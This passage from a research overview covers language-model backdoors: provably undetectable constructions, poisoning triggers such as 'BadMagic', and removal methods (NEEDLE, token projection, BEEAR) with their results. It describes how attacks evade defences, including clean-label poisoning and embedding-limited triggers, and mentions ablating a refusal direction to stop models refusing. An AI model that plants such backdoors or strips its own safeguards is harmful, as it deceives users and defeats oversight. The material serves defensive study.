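Yet when Khilar restored all the weights the method had read to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the trace that reveals the trigger. *LLM Forensics* found the same gap between detecting the backdoor and controlling it in Gaperon. Training can also make a model's internal signals harder to detect.

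### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change how any input is classified by altering the input slightly.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This guarantee applies to a customer who can query the classifier but can't inspect its weights.

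The second result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers customers who can see the weights and training data, but only for certain simple models. These models pass the input through randomly chosen features and then learn from the results. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses the random numbers in a special way. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require efficiently solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The problem is Continuous Learning With Errors for random Fourier features and sparse principal component analysis for networks with one hidden layer.

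Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks. Their honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution over weights, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a detector much. The proof requires three things:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences.
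- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor lets its owner find widely differing inputs that produce almost the same output, which is very different from a policy planted in a chatbot.

These results don't cover a language model backdoored only through poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker can't hide the trigger rule of such a backdoor in the same way. If the attacker can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

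However, the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or clean, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples. So the first triggered input can be hard to find even when the rule is easy to learn from examples. A failed search doesn't count against the attractor hypothesis, because a triggered state could be stable even if nobody can find an input that leads to it.

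## Can a backdoor be removed by editing the model's internals?

If a target behaviour depends on one direction in a model's activations, removing that direction should remove the behaviour. A defender who knows the trigger can measure the backdoor direction and edit the weights so that the model stops writing along it. Otherwise, the defender has to search for a direction that might have the same effect.

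Both approaches have disabled many planted triggers. This is good evidence that a few directions often carry a backdoor, but weak evidence about whether the backdoor is an attractor, because deleting a direction can remove either an attractor or an additive shift.

### Weight orthogonalisation

If a layer writes to the residual stream through a weight matrix W with input z, it adds Wz. For a direction d of length 1, weight orthogonalisation replaces W with

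W′ = W − d dᵀ W

The entries of dᵀW give the component of each column of W along d, and the edit subtracts that component from the column. The edit is rank-one because every column changes by a multiple of d.

Suppose that d = (0.6, 0.8) and that W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then dᵀW = (2, 3), and the edited matrix has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). The original matrix maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is 2 units along d plus 1 unit along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix maps the same input to (0.8, −0.6), so the edit removes the part along d and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged.

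*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this edit to stop chat models from refusing requests. Applying it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as removing the component along d from the activations at every layer while the model runs.

If the triggered state were an attractor, later layers could rebuild it after a single push, but not after d is deleted at every layer, because they can no longer write along d. In the tanh example, the clean and triggered states differ only in x, so holding x at 0 removes the difference between them. The same would happen with the map x → x, which has no attractors.

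### An edit that protects refusal

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) apply weight orthogonalisation to backdoors with a method called NEEDLE, which assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. They calculate the backdoor direction from 100 prompts, averaging activations over all tokens in the model's answers, and then remove the part of this direction that is parallel to the average clean activation.

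How well removal works depends on where the direction is measured. In one test, they deleted directions measured at different tokens, without the rest of the method. Deleting a direction measured at the last token of the prompt left the attack success rate at 100% in a Gemma model and 9% in a Qwen model. Deleting one averaged over the whole answer left it at 5.5% and 2.5%. In Gaperon, the trigger's signal passed through a single position, but measuring at that position alone doesn't always give a direction good enough for removal.

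Deleting the backdoor direction also made the models less safe, because that direction overlaps with the ones a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma model, the share of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting the main refusal direction still left a rise of 11.6 points, so Kim and colleagues protect four refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that refusals of harmless requests lie along a partly different direction from refusals of harmful ones.

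If b is the backdoor direction and the columns of R are the four refusal directions, the protected edit is

u = b − R Rᵀ b

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In the two-dimensional example, let b be the old d and let (1, 0) be the only refusal direction. The plain edit changes the output from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which cuts its refusal component from 2 to 0.8. The protected edit gives (2, −1.5), which keeps the refusal component at 2 and has no component along b, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. But it moves the output 2.5 units, compared with 2 for the plain edit. The size of the change grows as 1/‖u‖, so protecting refusal becomes more disruptive as b overlaps more with the refusal direction.

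Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order and adjust each feedforward block to restore the refusal components. With this correction, harmful answers in the same Gemma model rose by 5.8 points.

They planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The behaviours were an insult ("You are stupid!"), a fixed refusal, and a fake secret key inserted into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and one by a sentence giving the year. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the two versions. The last two columns show the effect of fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, first without the trigger and then with it added to every prompt.

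| Model and target behaviour | Before | After NEEDLE | Fine-tuned, no trigger | Fine-tuned, trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 100% | 1.8% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Gemma, refusal | 100% | 3.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemma, secret key | 98.5% | 0% | 96.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen, insult | 100% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen, refusal | 98.3% | 13.5% | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen, secret key | 99.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 87.8% |

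The average success rate of the six backdoors fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following saw relative drops of only 0.5% in Gemma and 0.7% in Qwen. Harmful answers rose by 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 points in Qwen. The fall in Qwen came from one backdoored model, where harmful answers dropped by 28.5 points, while in the other five they rose by an average of 1.2 points.

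Fine-tuning with the trigger did slightly better than NEEDLE on the insult and refusal backdoors, but failed on the secret-key backdoor. The secret-key comparison isn't quite fair, because NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction, while the fine-tuning used general prompts. The attack had taught the models to insert the key only into code, so they already answered most triggered general prompts normally, and fine-tuning had little error to correct, as with safety training on clean prompts.

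### What the deleted direction represents

In the insult and secret-key backdoors, the triggered and clean answers contain different words, so the difference between their activations partly reflects the text itself. When Kim and colleagues translated the directions into tokens, the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the secret-key backdoor gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Fragments of the trigger such as "MAGIC" also appeared. The edit might therefore stop the model from writing the planted words without removing the state that normally leads to them. A simple test would be to ask an edited model to quote the insult.

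The refusal backdoor provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues placed the same ordinary answer after the triggered and clean prompts, so any difference in activations had to come from the trigger. Deleting the direction computed from this difference reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.3% in Gemma and 13.5% in Qwen. The direction therefore carries something that helps cause the behaviour, rather than only reflecting the output. The higher remaining rate in Qwen is consistent with the deletion being less effective when refusal is protected, since Qwen's backdoor direction overlapped more with refusal.

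After the edit, Gemma's activations for the insult trigger returned to the clean position along the backdoor direction, as the method was designed to ensure. Their refusal component moved closer to normal but stayed above it. The success rate counts planted keywords, so it would not reflect this kind of remaining difference.

In one of their experiments, editing only layers 1 to 22 of a Gemma model reduced the insult's success rate to 0%, although layers 23 to 34 could still write along the backdoor direction. Those later layers didn't rebuild the behaviour, which is evidence against a triggered state that they can restore from almost nothing. The result provides little evidence about recovery from a small disturbance, because deleting a direction from 22 layers would probably push the model out of any basin.

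NEEDLE also worked on backdoors that weren't confined to a small set of added weights. It reduced the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In models whose attackers had fine-tuned every language-model weight, it reduced the backdoor to 5% for Gemma and 2% for Qwen.

### Hiding one token from the early layers

Khilar edited the other end of the process, where the model reads the trigger. Using the token that the weight scan had ranked first, Khilar projected that token's direction out of the weights in layers 0 to 5. An edit of this kind has the form

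W′ = W − W x xᵀ

where x is the token's direction, scaled to length 1. The edited matrix gives zero for an input along x, so it no longer responds to that part of its input.

The test covered 17 backdoored copies of SmolLM2-360M, trained to name capital cities. When the trigger was present, the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. To pass, an edited model had to have a backdoor success rate below 10%, with accuracy within 5 points of its original level and perplexity on ordinary text within 5% of its original level.

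| Treatment | Mean attack success | Accuracy without the trigger | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | – |
| Top-ranked token projected out | 0.14 | 0.82 | 14 of 17 |
| Top three tokens projected out | 0.30 | 0.61 | 6 of 17 |
| Random token projected out | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0 of 17 |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0 of 17 |

The mean attack success of 0.14 is not typical of any model. The averages and spreads for the five trigger designs imply that attack success was close to 0 in 14 models, close to 1 in two, and about 0.33 in one. In the two models where the edit failed completely, the scan had probably picked the wrong token. In one it picked "phase", which came from a decoy phrase. In the other it picked "capital", and projecting that token out of a model trained on capital cities seems to have destroyed its accuracy. In the model at 0.33, the scan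 had found a real trigger token, but the edit only partly worked.

Projecting out a random, unrelated token still reduced the mean success rate by 35 points, so part of the effect of projecting out the trigger token may come from disturbing the early layers in any way. The random edit also raised perplexity by 23%, compared with 1% for the trigger token. But in three models that Khilar edited by hand, projecting out two random tokens had almost no effect.

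The edit also seems to contradict Khilar's earlier result, in which restoring the scanned weights to their original values did not remove the backdoor. One explanation is that the original early layers already recognise ordinary words and pass them on, which is enough for the later layers to respond to the trigger. The projection stops the early layers from reading the trigger word.

If so, the edit acts much like a filter on the input. Khilar compared the two in six more models. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5% on average, and editing the weights reduced it to 10%. A model that can't detect the trigger never enters its triggered state, so removing a backdoor this way doesn't show whether that state is a direction, a circuit or an attractor. It does suggest that the trigger often activates the backdoor mainly through a single token's direction.

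### Searching for a shift without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure its direction. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this by searching for a shift in the activations that brings out unwanted behaviour. They had plotted the layer 9 activations of several backdoored models and found that each trigger moved the activations for different prompts in a fairly uniform direction.

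BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first looks for a single shift δ, added to the last few tokens at layer 9, that makes the model comply with many different harmful requests. It minimises the average over prompts of

ℓ( f(x, δ), harmful answer ) − ℓ( f(x, δ), safe answer )

where ℓ is the usual loss and f(x, δ) is the model's output with the shift added. The harmful answer can be as short as "Sure". The second step keeps δ in place and trains the weights to give safe answers anyway, along with normal answers to ordinary prompts. Then the search starts again on the updated model.

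The method worked well on all eight backdoors in the original study. For five planted in Llama-2 by fine-tuning, attack success rates fell from between 83% and 91% to between 0% and 9%. For two planted by tampering with the human feedback used in reinforcement learning, they fell from 99% and 95% to 1% and 3%. A sleeper agent that had written insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks wrote it on none afterwards. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful a model's answers are, rose slightly.

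Searching in activations also had an advantage over searching for trigger words. When the real trigger came before the prompt but the word search placed its words after the prompt, retraining on the words it found left the backdoor's success rate at 79%. BEEAR, which searches in activations, reduced the rate to 8% and took about six minutes, compared with 21 hours for the word search.

The sleeper-agent result is less impressive than it looks because the defenders knew the target behaviour unusually well. They took their examples of unwanted code from the same dataset that supplied the poisoned examples. Zeng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the defender looks for a different kind of behaviour from the one the attacker planted.

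Later tests of BEEAR had mixed results. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, the attack success rate fell only from 93% to 59%.

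Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that how the attacker plants the backdoor can matter even more. The standard method is to change the answers in poisoned training examples, but in clean-label poisoning the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target answer. On the same Llama model, the average attack success rate after BEEAR was 17% for the standard backdoors and 90% for the clean-label ones.

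To find the reason, they used a sparse autoencoder to examine the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in a Gemma model. For standard backdoors, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the trigger was in a poisoned model's input. For clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 were, and more of the features also took part in ordinary processing. A single shared shift describes a backdoor less well when it is spread over features like these.

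Restoring the suspicious features to their values in an unpoisoned model worked on both types of backdoor. On Llama, it brought average attack success below 10% for each type. But Zeng, Niu and colleagues report the best result for each backdoor among settings that had little effect on accuracy, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't choose the setting that way.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist BEEAR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEEAR against EmbedX, an attack that limits how far the trigger moves the model's embeddings, and found that this limit made the backdoor much harder to remove. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, BEEAR left the attack's success rate almost unchanged.

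Even when BEEAR works, its shift may not resemble the one the trigger causes, a mismatch Qin and colleagues found with steering vectors. Training a model to refuse under many such shifts might simply make refusal more robust, weakening the backdoor as a side effect.

### Whether the behaviour has gone

When a rank-one edit removes a backdoor, it suggests that the backdoor depends on a low-dimensional change in the activations rather than a large, scattered one. NEEDLE's results on the refusal backdoor are the strongest evidence for this account, but the clean-label results show that it doesn't fit every backdoor. Neither result rules out an attractor, since two attractors can differ along a single direction.

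It is also unclear whether an edit removes the behaviour or only one way of triggering it. These studies all measured success mainly on triggers the researchers had planted. Kim and colleagues also tested prompts without a trigger and found that the target behaviour stayed rare, but ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal another trigger. Repaired image classifiers still gave the target label for other patterns, though these may have been ordinary adversarial examples.

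Two results suggest that inputs other than the planted trigger are worth testing in language models. In one of Khilar's models, the backdoor still worked on 23% of prompts after "ledger" was deleted from the trigger "Violet ledger:". Iwahana and colleagues had planted a random string as the trigger in Llama, but the word "BadMagic", which they had not yet used in that model's training, produced harmful compliance 33% of the time, compared with 5% without any trigger.

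Iwahana and colleagues also came closest to testing removal on triggers the defender hadn't seen. They planted a second backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and then trained the model to refuse when that word appeared, an approach similar to *Backdoor Collapse*. In Llama, this reduced the success rate of the unknown triggers (a random string, a writing style and a grammatical pattern) to between 1% and 7%. When one model contained all three, a single round of removal disabled them all. Before removal, the directions for different kinds of trigger had cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle and later layers, so triggers with the same target behaviour seem to share part of their path through the model. When the two backdoors had different targets, removing one didn't reliably remove the other.

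A stronger test of an edited model would try near variants of the trigger, such as a different year, and then search for new prompts that bring back the target behaviour. Running the same search on a model that never had the backdoor would show how many of these prompts are ordinary jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues also suggest testing whether a removed backdoor can be relearned. If an unpoisoned model needed 90 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour and the edited model needed only 10, the edit would have disabled the trigger but left much of the backdoor in the weights.
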